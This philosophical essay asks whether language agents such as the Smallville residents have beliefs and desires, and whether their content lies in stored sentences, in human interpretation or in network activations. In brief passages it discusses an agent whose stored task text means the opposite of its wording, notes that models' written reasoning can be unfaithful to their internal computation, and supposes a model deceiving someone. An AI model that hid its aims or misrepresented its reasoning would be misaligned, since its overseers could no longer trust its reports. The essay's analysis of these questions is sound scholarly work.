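According to representationalists, to believe or desire that P is to have an inner representation with the content P and the right causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this view special weight because the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably hold some form of it about belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test language agents against three conditions from Jerry Fodor, who held that a psychological theory is committed to beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet all three.

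The states must be *semantically evaluable*, meaning they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that English sentences clearly are. "The refrigerator is empty" is true if the refrigerator is empty. This assumes that the sentence has its English meaning in the agent, and not just for the people who read the file.

The states must also have causal powers. The interviews in Smallville are evidence that they do, because Abigail's answer about Rajiv depended on whether she had access to her observations. However, the comparison did not separate the effect of the observations' meaning from the effect of their wording.

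Finally, the generalisations of commonsense psychology must be largely true of the states. For example, people who want something and believe that a certain action will get it tend to take that action if nothing else stops them, and people who come to believe that a shop has closed tend to stop planning to shop there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that one can reason about an agent's behaviour from its stored beliefs and desires, and this is plainly true of Isabella's preparations. The agents who walked into shops after closing time fit this claim less well. Some exceptions are acceptable, as they are in any theory of human belief, but Park and colleagues did not measure how often the agents' actions followed from their stored sentences.

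Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agents meet the three conditions, and then claim that "their language of thought is English!" Fodor defended the language of thought hypothesis, according to which thinking consists of operations on inner sentences. The parts of these sentences can be recombined, so a thinker who can represent that Maria likes Klaus can also represent that Klaus likes Maria. Fodor did not think that the human inner language was English or any other language people speak. Nobody has found a sentence of it written in a brain, whereas a language agent's sentences are stored in a file that anyone can open and read.

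The agent's memory file is in English, but it is harder to say whether the agent thinks in English, because the network turns each sentence into numbers before processing it and produces words only at the end. An agent that writes out its reasoning step by step does more of its work in English than one that goes straight from an observation to an action. But in either case, the step from one sentence to the next happens inside the network.

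### Lewis's way of finding beliefs

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system. This says little until somebody specifies the role. David Lewis proposed to take it from the platitudes that everyone accepts about the mind. One first collects the platitudes, then replaces each mental term with a variable, and then looks for the states that fit. With only one platitude, the procedure would go like this:

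Seeing a lit burner causes a person to have the *belief that the stove is on*. That belief and the *desire for a safe house* together cause the person to turn the stove off.

∃x ∃y (seeing a lit burner causes x, and x together with y causes one to turn the stove off)

The second line is a *Ramsey sentence*. It means that there are two states with these causes and effects, but it doesn't use the words "belief" or "desire". Lewis's version would cover all the platitudes at once, which would leave far fewer candidates. If a state of the agent fits the description of x, that state is the belief.

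In a Smallville agent, the stored sentence "The stove is on" is a natural candidate for x, and a sentence about keeping the house safe is one for y. This theory would then support the view that the sentences are the beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it does so "more or less directly", because the sentences are designed to function in accordance with the platitudes. But being designed to do so isn't enough, just as it wasn't for the older belief-desire-intention programs. The activations that the network computes from the stove sentence are also a candidate for x, because they are part of the same causal chain between seeing the burner and turning off the stove.

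### How Isabella's desires were written down

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a stored desire is a declarative sentence whose content is "You desire that P", and that each agent's initial description contains such sentences. But the descriptions are not worded that way. John Lin's describes him as a shopkeeper who loves to help people. An example description of Isabella, from a tutorial on the system that Park and colleagues built, lists her as "friendly, outgoing, hospitable" and says that she loves to make people feel welcome. Both are written in the third person. The closest thing to a stated desire is the starting notion for the party, given in the abstract of *Generative Agents*, that one agent "wants to throw" it.

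The claim was about content, not wording, so a charitable reader could accept "Isabella wants to throw a party" as having the same content. But this is a declarative sentence in her memory stream, so the proposal for beliefs makes it her belief that she wants to throw a party, and the proposal for desires makes it the desire itself. People can be wrong about what they want. A student may sincerely believe she wants to be a doctor and discover after a year of medical school that she never did. If one sentence is both the belief and the desire, an agent could not be wrong about itself in this way.

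Philosophers sometimes picture a mind as having a belief box and a desire box, which stand for different causal roles. The same inner sentence, "there is a party at Hobbs Cafe", is a belief in the first box and a desire in the second. Smallville has only one box, the memory stream, which holds facts, traits and aims alike. Only the model's response to the words when it writes a plan separates "Isabella wants to throw a party" from "Maria is studying for a chemistry test". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could say that the first sentence is a desire because it leads to planning, and that its also being true of Isabella is a side effect. That would be a sensible reply, but it classifies the sentence by its effects, when they had relied on its content.

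The file does support another part of their argument. They doubt that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent. If one prompt describes a cafe owner and the next describes a burglar, the model will write plans for both. A stored aim can go back into the prompt each time, so the agent can still be working towards the same party a day later. This is a reason to expect the agent's desires to be more stable than the model's, but it doesn't show how stable they are, since the stored text can change too, as it did when Isabella became interested in English literature.

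### Theories on which the agents may fall short

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge some exceptions, including *psychofunctionalism*, which defines belief and desire by their roles in a scientific theory of human cognition instead of in common sense. A language agent works so differently from a person that it may have no states with those roles. Ned Block and others have objected that psychofunctionalism is "chauvinistic" because it would deny beliefs to anything that isn't built like us. This objection is fair if the scientific theory includes details about neurons, but less convincing if the theory describes general features of belief, such as the fact that learning one thing changes many other beliefs without anyone having to retrieve them.

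Schwitzgebel holds that belief involves dispositions to act, to reason and to have conscious experiences. For example, someone who believes the refrigerator is empty is disposed to feel surprised on finding it full. On his view, something with only some of these dispositions is a borderline believer, so an agent without consciousness could be a borderline believer but not a full one. The *hedonic theory* of desire implies that such an agent would have no desires at all, because it holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case.

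Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't tie belief or desire to consciousness, and that they are probably right not to. If intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. They also find it conceivable for someone to want to do their duty but get no pleasure from it. The alien example shows that we would be willing to attribute beliefs without settling whether the aliens were conscious, but a follower of Schwitzgebel could reply that we would be assuming they were, or attributing belief only provisionally.

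Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also argue, in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, that if global workspace theory is true, language agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. On that theory, information is conscious when it enters a central workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the mind. If both the theory and their application of it are right, an agent with a suitable architecture could meet Schwitzgebel's standard for belief too. But theories of consciousness are at least as disputed as theories of belief.

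A footnote to *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* raises a further doubt. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects desire with learning from reward, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave open whether genuine desires must be related to such learning in ways that language agents cannot imitate. Running an agent doesn't change its model's weights, so a successful party can strengthen Isabella's wish for parties only through what gets written in her file.

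### The novelist and the puppeteer

If playing the right role is enough for having beliefs, the characters in some novels might have them. *AI Wellbeing* describes an author who first gives each character a full set of beliefs and desires and specifies the world they live in. At every step she works out and writes down what each character would do, given what they believe, want and observe, and how the objects around them would change. She does in her head roughly what the software does in Smallville.

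Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't dismiss the case. They point out that a simulated object can have states that play roles, as when a setting inside a program determines the size of its text. The author's method is also a kind of simulation. A human placed in a simulated world would surely still have beliefs, so the characters' unreal world doesn't rule out their having beliefs.

Their solution is to add the condition that a system has beliefs and desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without referring to another entity's mental states about that behaviour. However complex a marionette's behaviour, hardly anyone would credit it with beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The novelist's characters fail the condition because she decides what each of them does. Companies also fail it. If Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files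 the papers, and explaining the lawsuit requires referring to that lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

The condition is plausible for marionettes, but it has to be applied carefully to people. A soldier who turns left on command does so because an officer wanted him to, yet he still has beliefs. Presumably he meets the condition because his own understanding of the order also helps explain why he turns, whereas a marionette understands nothing. The same reasoning would help the case for Isabella. The researchers wanted her to plan a party, and any explanation of her planning it has to mention that. But they had no thoughts about her asking Maria to help with the decorations, and the stored text and the model produced that request.

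The model itself is the harder case. In online discussion of their work on safety, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared prompting an agent's model to asking how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act. The novelist asks herself the same question. If the model has beliefs about what Isabella would do, then another entity's thoughts about her behaviour explain her behaviour, and she is a marionette by their own condition.

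They could reply that the model has no such beliefs. Their doubts about the desires of bare models suggest this reply, but a thing could have beliefs about Isabella without having stable desires. Or they could deny that the model is another entity, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a person's cortex is not her puppeteer. The comparison is strained in Smallville, where the same model served all 25 residents, though in separate calls. The marionette condition therefore doesn't settle whether language agents have beliefs until one decides whether the model is part of the agent or something that thinks about it.

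### A task list that stores the opposite

In their safety argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that an agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored beliefs and desires. A reader of the version they posted online objected with the example of a modified BabyAGI, an agent that keeps its tasks in a queue. If a programmer added a function that saved the opposite of each task and reversed it when the agent needed it, an agent that was going to write a poem about existential risk would have "Do not write a poem about existential risk" in its file. Anyone who read the file literally would think the agent planned the opposite of what it was going to do.

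They replied that they had not meant that stored text plays the same role in every architecture. In the altered agent, a stored sentence means the opposite of what it means in English, so the stored prohibition on writing the poem is a plan to write it. They argued that one can work out from any particular agent's architecture how to translate its stored text into what the text means in that agent. The translation leaves an ordinary agent's sentences unchanged and adds a "not" to the altered agent's. This is enough to identify the agent's aims, even if the sentences don't have exactly their usual meanings.

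The reply works for this example, partly because it is an easy one. The added function restores the task before the model receives it, so the prompt still contains the request for a poem. The model writes one because it has learned from English text what usually follows such a request. The file stores the task in a simple code, as it would if the scaffold saved every task as an arbitrary number and used a table to turn the numbers back into sentences. Either way, the English words affect the model through the prompt, so the file doesn't need to contain them.

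The English words therefore still have causal effects wherever the model processes them. Their ordinary meaning is also a sensible first guess at what the stored sentences mean, because a model trained on English will probably respond to "poem" in ways that have to do with poems. But on this reply, what the sentences mean depends on what the agent does with them, so the English reading is a hypothesis that can be tested and may be wrong.

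When the reversal is in the scaffold, checking it is easy because a programmer can read the code. If training had led the network itself to treat "approved" as "rejected", no line of code would show this, and one would have to work out the translation by experimenting with the agent's behaviour. Without some limit on what counts as a translation, one could also translate a file of notes about fonts into a plan for a party by pairing each note with whatever the agent did next. A useful translation must be fairly simple and must predict actions that nobody used to work it out.

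This weakens the earlier argument that the agents meet Fodor's first condition. *AI Wellbeing* treats it as obvious that the stored sentences can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, because they are in English. But "Do not write a poem about existential risk" is also in English, and according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own reply, it doesn't have its English meaning in the altered agent. So a stored sentence can't get its content from being in English. It would have to get its content from its role in the agent, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't explain how a sentence's role could make it be about stoves.

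## The view that the sentences have meaning only for the people who write and read them

Sceptics think the sentences in an agent's notes have meaning only because people write and read them, like the sentences in a cookbook. A cookbook contains many true sentences about stoves, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about stoves. If the sceptics are right, "The stove is on" means something to a programmer who opens the memory file and nothing to the agent, no matter how much of the agent's behaviour the note causes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal is open to this objection.

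### A room with a camera

John Searle gave the best-known argument for the sceptical view in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself alone in a room with a rule book, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and passes out other characters, which the people outside take for sensible answers. He understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program cannot produce understanding, because a program also handles symbols only by their form. He held that any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who write and use the program.

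Searle expected someone to suggest putting the program in a robot with a television camera and motors. He replied that the camera would only send more symbols to the man in the room, and that the man would not know that some of the symbols he sent back moved the robot's arms. A Smallville agent is a lot like this robot, except that it receives sentences from the server instead of camera images. For Searle, the action loop would just be more text to process.

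A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. For a language agent, the whole system would be the model, the scaffold and the memory file. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, and so contain the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. This assumes that he would be aware of any understanding the memorised rules produced, which a defender of the reply can deny.

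Even if Searle is right about understanding, the note could still be about the stove. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Searle asked whether a computer could understand its symbols, whereas Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols could have meaning at all. Harnad's example was someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters. An agent's memory file has the same problem, since a search for "stove" returns only more sentences.

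### The octopus and the second cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a *communicative intent* that people can use e to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Communicative intents concern things outside language, but a model trained only on text receives only the expressions. They argue that no amount of text makes up for the missing intents.

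In Bender and Koller's example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes smoothly. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar words. The reply makes sense to A only because she assumes someone meant something by it. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help her, because it has never learned what objects the word "stick" refers to.

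Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible replies to practical questions of this kind. They therefore restate the example so that A might never notice the substitution, and ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then. This version no longer implies that models will fail at anything, so it depends entirely on the intuition that the messages would be meaningless.

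An agent is in a somewhat better position than the octopus. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form, and accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with the right kind of additional data. They also say that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds such as computer file systems, so a simulated stove on a server is outside language in their sense. In another example, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub without seeing any program run, and then has to execute one. Colleagues objected that the code would include unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret the tests would have partial grounding.

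A programming agent can run a program and get the result, and a Smallville agent that turns off its stove can later receive the observation that the stove is off. The octopus had no such pairings of words with results. But the results reach the model as text, and running the agent doesn't train the model on them. Bender and Koller could reply that this only gives the model a second source of text.

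### A library that coins names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop the comparison with books. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. Their version, *bibliotechnism*, adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

A bibliotechnist has to explain how text that no person wrote can mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish *basic* meaning, which words have when a being with beliefs, desires and intentions produces them, from *derivative* meaning, which words inherit from such uses. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects them to what the biographer wrote.

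Lederman and Mahowald argue that copying words from human texts isn't enough to make a new sentence meaningful. If a program draws words at random from those texts and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that each word has meaning but the sentence doesn't, any more than sand that the wind has blown into the shape of letters. If another program takes that sentence from a book and swaps in a different name, its output "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models similarly pass on the intelligibility of their training text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

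This makes the sceptical view more plausible, because a sceptic can now accept that "The stove is on" has meaning even if a model wrote it and no person reads it. The meaning would come from the people who wrote the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Yet if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training data had called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses. In a second example, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist before the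 model produced them.

Human intentions might still enter somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply them, but models without such training probably coin names too.
- The makers of a thermometer intend its numbers to stand for temperatures, so it can report a temperature nobody has ever thought about. The makers of a model might have a similarly general intention. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
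- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random process could have generated the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option for a bibliotechnist, but worry that it would give meaning to too many things. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from them, but the frogs would not be using the English word.

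The problem disappears if models have intentions, because a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. They don't think having these attitudes requires consciousness. In the preprint (Lederman and Mahowald 2024), they concluded more firmly that models have a limited form of agency. In the published version, they also express some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that the new names refer. This position seems reasonable for Marion Starlight, because a reader can identify Robespierre from the description even if the name refers to nobody.

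The same question applies to the stove in Smallville, since no training text mentions Isabella's stove. But the researchers labelled an object "stove" and wrote the code that turns its state into English. The note can therefore get its meaning the same way the thermometer's reading does, even though nobody was thinking about that stove at the time. The example of the two teams matters little here, because Smallville had only one set of builders, who intended its sentences to describe the town.

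This view has more difficulty explaining a name that an agent gives to something it has made. When a programming agent writes and names a new function, using that name in later code makes the computer run the function. The action loop therefore ties the name to the function, whatever any reader thinks. A sceptic can reply that computers treat every function name this way, including names in programs that nobody would credit with intentions.

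### Words with a history

Other philosophers look for a word's connection to the world in its history. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, summarise an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. If a friend texts you claiming that the mathematician Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, the message is about Peano because a chain of uses connects the friend's word to him, but if ants happen to trace the same sentence, it is about nobody. The words in a model's training text have histories like the friend's, so on this argument the model's word "Peano" can refer to Peano too. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also traces any grounding to human practice. It argues that when people refer to things, they leave traces in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

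Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to what a community knows about it. Consumers rely on what the community already knows, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers, but that consumers use words meaningfully in the full sense. He is claiming that the models' words have public meaning, and he doubts that the models have mental states with content.

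An agent with an action loop might also be a producer. If Isabella observed her stove burning and told Maria, information about the stove would enter the town's conversations through her. Whether she is a producer depends on whether receiving the sentence "the stove is burning" from the server counts as dealing directly with the stove.

Baggio and Murphy object that historical chains can explain how names and words like "water" refer, but not "here" and "now", whose reference depends on the speaker's place and time. They ask what location a language model could refer to with "here". Without a context, "The stove is on" could likewise be about any stove at any time. This objection is weaker against agents than against bare models, because the scaffold can supply a place and time. A Smallville agent, for example, has a position on the map and timestamped notes. Baggio and Murphy also insist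 that referring requires communicative intentions, which they think models lack. This can't settle the matter for agents, because whether they have intentions is part of the dispute.

The history of a word doesn't make its meaning the agent's own, since "stove" has the same history in a cookbook. To show that the meaning belongs to the agent, one would have to point to how the agent uses the word or how it came to use it that way.

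### What past success can explain

*Teleosemantics* explains content by the function a state has acquired through selection or learning. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, something in its brain misrepresents the dirt as a fly. This is possible because natural selection favoured frogs whose brains, eyes and tongues caught flies. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main versions of the theory, holds that a representation has to do its job by corresponding to conditions in the world, as a bee's dance corresponds to the presence of nectar. This excludes hearts, which have a function but don't represent anything. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), similarly holds that a state's content is the information that explains how a system succeeds at tasks that evolution or learning has stabilised.

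On this kind of view, the stove note is about the burner if the agent's history selected for a way of working that depends on such notes matching the burners they describe. Learning to predict text doesn't obviously provide that history. Grindrod points out that a model could learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that prediction involves only words and so cannot give a model's outputs meaning, though Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified this view.

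Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can provide the right history in some cases. They focus on *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to something in the world. Researchers also use "grounding" for connecting a word to a sensory image or to facts in a database, but these only connect one representation to another. Giving an agent a camera or a memory it can search would therefore not be enough for referential grounding.

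Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that to represent something, an internal state needs a causal connection to that thing, which can run through other people's writing, and a function that involves the world. They argue that a model's internal states can acquire such a function in two ways. In preference fine-tuning, people judge the model's answers, and training changes the weights to make preferred answers more likely. If people prefer true answers, this can select for internal states that track the facts. Training on prediction alone may also select for such states in limited domains. For example, keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move in a written record of a game. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything.

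Grindrod objects that fine-tuning plays too small a part. GPT-3 was already impressive before fine-tuning, so it would be strange if fine-tuning gave it content it had lacked. But if content depends on history, a short period of the right kind of training could matter more than a long period of another kind. Teleosemantics also doesn't require impressive abilities for content, since it attributes content to frogs. A more serious worry is that people reward answers that *seem* true to them, so training might select for states that track the raters' opinions rather than the facts. Raters' opinions usually match the facts about everyday things like stoves, but no rater had compared a model's answers with the stoves of Smallville, because those did not yet exist.

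Grindrod applies Millikan's theory in another way. Her theory holds that a declarative sentence has the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and that words have functions because people kept reproducing them for what they did. A model that has learned when and why people use "stove" may be continuing that history. In an agent, one call to the model writes a note and a later call uses it to plan, so the two calls are something like a speaker and a hearer. Whether the later call forms a belief from the note is still an open question.

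### Feedback in the weights and feedback in the notes

When Isabella turns off a burning stove, her memory stream gains some sentences but the model's weights stay the same. Adding sentences isn't selection, and although the scaffold favours recently retrieved memories, it does so whether or not they helped. Reflexion likewise keeps the last three criticisms regardless of how well they worked.

Voyager comes closer to selection, because a program enters its library only after GPT-4 judges that it has succeeded in the game. A teleosemanticist therefore has a better case for content in Voyager's library than in Isabella's memory stream, but the case is still modest, because one check by another model call is much less than a history of repeated success.

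Feedback stored as text also can't create the connection between a word and what it refers to. A criticism such as "look in the drawer first" can give an agent new information about drawers, but only if the model already responds appropriately to the word "drawer". Training could help to create that connection, because it changes the model's weights and so can change how the model responds to the word itself.

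In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn through reinforcement can satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that have brought reward. According to Butlin, systems that also use a model of their environment to search through possible futures may be capable of a form of acting for reasons.

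The residents of Smallville fit this account poorly. They receive no reward for what happens in the town, and any reward their model received in training came before the town existed. Reflexion's agents do improve with feedback, and they might count as learners in Butlin's sense if improvement were all that mattered. But they improve by having a model process the criticism, so the limitation about drawers applies to them too.

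A model trained on whole agent runs would fit better. If training reinforced the steps that led to an agent's code passing its tests, notes such as "the tests are failing" would have helped to bring about the successes that shaped the weights. Such a note might be about the tests for much the same reason that the frog's brain state is about flies, and the action loop would be part of the history that gives the note its content.

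### Which stove the note is about

Even if an agent's words refer to things, it is unclear what "stove" refers to in Smallville. The use of the word traces back to metal stoves in people's kitchens, and the town has none. If the note is about a stove of that kind, it is either false or about nothing.

David Chalmers offers another answer in "The Virtual and the Real" and the later book *Reality+*, where he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data structures with causal powers. On his view, a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it calculates, but a virtual kitten isn't a real kitten. A virtual stove presumably isn't a real stove either, but a note could still be about it. "The stove is on" would then be true when the digital stove is in the right state, and false when someone has turned it off without the agent knowing. Other philosophers think virtual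 objects are fictional, in which case the note would be true only within a story about the town.

If Chalmers is right, Isabella's note is about a data structure in a program, even though the note describes it as a stove. In the same way, a sailor who calls a whale a fish is still talking about the whale.

Chalmers also argues that if people had always lived in a simulation, their words would refer to the digital objects around them and most of their ordinary beliefs would be true. Isabella differs from them because her model learned the word "stove" from people with physical stoves. She is more like someone who has recently moved into a virtual house and kept their old vocabulary. Her word "stove" may still mean the physical kind in general, but "the stove" in her note refers to the digital one, because her observations come from it and her actions change it.

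Smallville's stove is simple even for a virtual object. Its state is just a stored phrase, and the model that writes the notes often writes that phrase too. But the stored state doesn't depend on Isabella's notes. A user can change it, other agents can observe it, and Isabella can be wrong about it. These are good reasons to think that her note is about the stove on the server, if it is about anything. The case is easier to make for a programming agent whose notes mention files and tests, because the words "file" and "test" could already refer to digital things when people wrote the training text.

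## The view that any content lies in the network's activations

Suppose Klaus's memory stream contains the sentence "The party is at five." The sentence can affect where Klaus goes only after the scaffold copies it into a prompt and the network turns it into activations. This suggests that if anything in a language agent represents the party, the activations do. On this view, the stored sentence is like a note on a fridge door that the agent consults, and the agent's belief, if it has one, forms inside the network as it processes the sentence.

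In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for mental states in a language model's activations, not in its text. (Simon Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*, which put an agent's beliefs in its stored sentences.) Goldstein and Levinstein ask what language models believe, and leave aside the separate question of whether the models' sentences mean anything. Similarly, if someone who knows no French recites French sentences phonetically, we can ask what she believes without asking whether the sentences mean anything when she says them.

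### What the network does with the sentence

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "five" can come to reflect that five is the time of a party. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the final list for the last token. If s is the sentence and a is the complete set of activations at one layer, for every token in the prompt, then

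P(next token | a, s) = P(next token | a)

The sentence affects the output only through the activations. If someone swapped in the activations for "seven" and left the file unchanged, the model would continue as though the note read "seven".

It doesn't follow that the sentence has no content. A shouted warning also affects a listener only through what happens in her brain, but it still means something. Each layer of the network likewise affects the output only through the next layer, so the same argument would leave content only in the last list of numbers before the model picks a word. Being the last cause before an action isn't what makes something a belief. The equation does show that nobody can tell what a stored sentence means to the agent without finding out what the network does with it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini came close to accepting this when they said that "Do not write a poem"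 could mean the opposite in an altered agent.

### When a pattern of activations represents something

To find out whether activations carry a piece of information, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the activations alone. One measure of how much two things reveal about each other is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

If the party is equally likely to be at four, five, six or seven, and the hour can always be determined from the activations, then the activations carry 2 bits of information about the hour. But the sentence in the file also carries 2 bits, and so would a copy of it in a code that the network couldn't use. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) concludes that a system can have high mutual information with something without representing it. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that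 correlation doesn't determine what a state represents. A pattern that correlates with parties at five may correlate equally well with prompts that contain the word "five".

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore asks for more than information. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise them, her criteria are:

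- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property it represents. A probe could tell from the activations that Klaus's party is at five.
- *Use*: the model uses the pattern in the right way to do its task. Changing the pattern to the one for seven should lead the model to plan for Klaus to arrive at seven.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, in principle, be wrong. The network might produce the pattern for five when the party is at seven.

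Harding had linguistic properties in mind, such as whether a noun is singular, so for her a pattern is wrong if it doesn't fit the text. An agent's activations can fit the text but be wrong about the agent's situation. Suppose Isabella moves the party to six, but the note in Klaus's prompt still gives the time as five. Activations that match the note are correct if they represent the time given in the prompt, but mistaken if they represent when the party is. There is a case for the second reading because the model uses these activations to determine when Klaus should leave the library, but the information criterion alone would favour the first.

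*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task. The same pattern might represent the hour while the model is planning Klaus's afternoon but not while it is writing his small talk. This would make it hard to call the pattern a belief, because a person can use one belief about a party for planning, conversation and choosing what to wear.

### What a belief would need

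Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief in particular, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to mark a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and to use that mark in generating text.

| Requirement | What it demands | For "the party is at five" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on claims where the model should know the answer | With the invitation in the prompt, the network marks the claim as true |
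| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and survive rewording | "The party starts at 5 p.m." gets the same mark, and "The party is not at five" gets the opposite one |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the marks works for different subjects | A probe that works for party times also works for stoves and friendships |
| Use | The model relies on the marks, as it would on beliefs, to decide what to write | Switching the mark to "false" makes Klaus's plans worse |

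None of these is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein report that the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original data. A similar problem would arise in Smallville, where "true" and "stated in the notes" nearly always coincide. To tell them apart, a researcher would need cases where a note is out of date and the prompt also contains a newer observation that contradicts it.

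Coherence has the opposite weakness, because too many things satisfy it. The claims that most Westerners believe might form a fairly coherent set without being what the model believes. Use is the hardest requirement to test, since what a model does with a belief depends on what else is happening inside it. A model trying to deceive someone about the party would also do better if it represented the time correctly. Uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein admit, is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might keep track of truth in a different way for every subject, and they grant that it would still have beliefs in some sense.

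They also explain that they look inside the network because a bare model does little besides produce text. It doesn't plan far ahead, and paying it for accurate forecasts would be pointless. This reason is weaker for a language agent. Klaus, for example, walks to a particular place at a particular time, and anyone can compare this behavior with what a probe finds in the activations. An action loop therefore makes it easier to test whether the agent uses a representation, even for someone who thinks the content is all in the network.

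### Solving for beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a more ambitious programme, which looks for *propositional attitudes*. These are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as that the party is at five. Chalmers argues that finding concepts, the aim of much research on the insides of networks, doesn't show which proposition a system represents. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". On his account, researchers also need to identify the attitude, because a system that represents an earthquake might be predicting one, supposing one for the sake of argument, or aiming to cause one.

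The goal of the programme is *thought logging*, a system that would take the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and list its attitudes over time. An invented log for Isabella might include:

```
Judge (credence 0.95): the party is at five
Goal: Maria comes to the party
Judge (credence 0.8): if I invite Maria, she will come
Action: invite Maria
```

A thought log like this resembles Isabella's memory stream, but the model writes the memory stream, whereas the log would come from an analysis of the network. The log could therefore include a judgment that the model never wrote down, or one that contradicts what it wrote. Chalmers calls written reasoning "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences, and warns that it is often unfaithful to what happens inside the model and leaves a lot out. Stored notes may be unfaithful or incomplete in the same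 way.

Nobody has built a thought logger, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He notes that probes suit belief better than goals. To train a probe on belief, researchers need to know which claims are true, but they have no such independent record of a model's goals.

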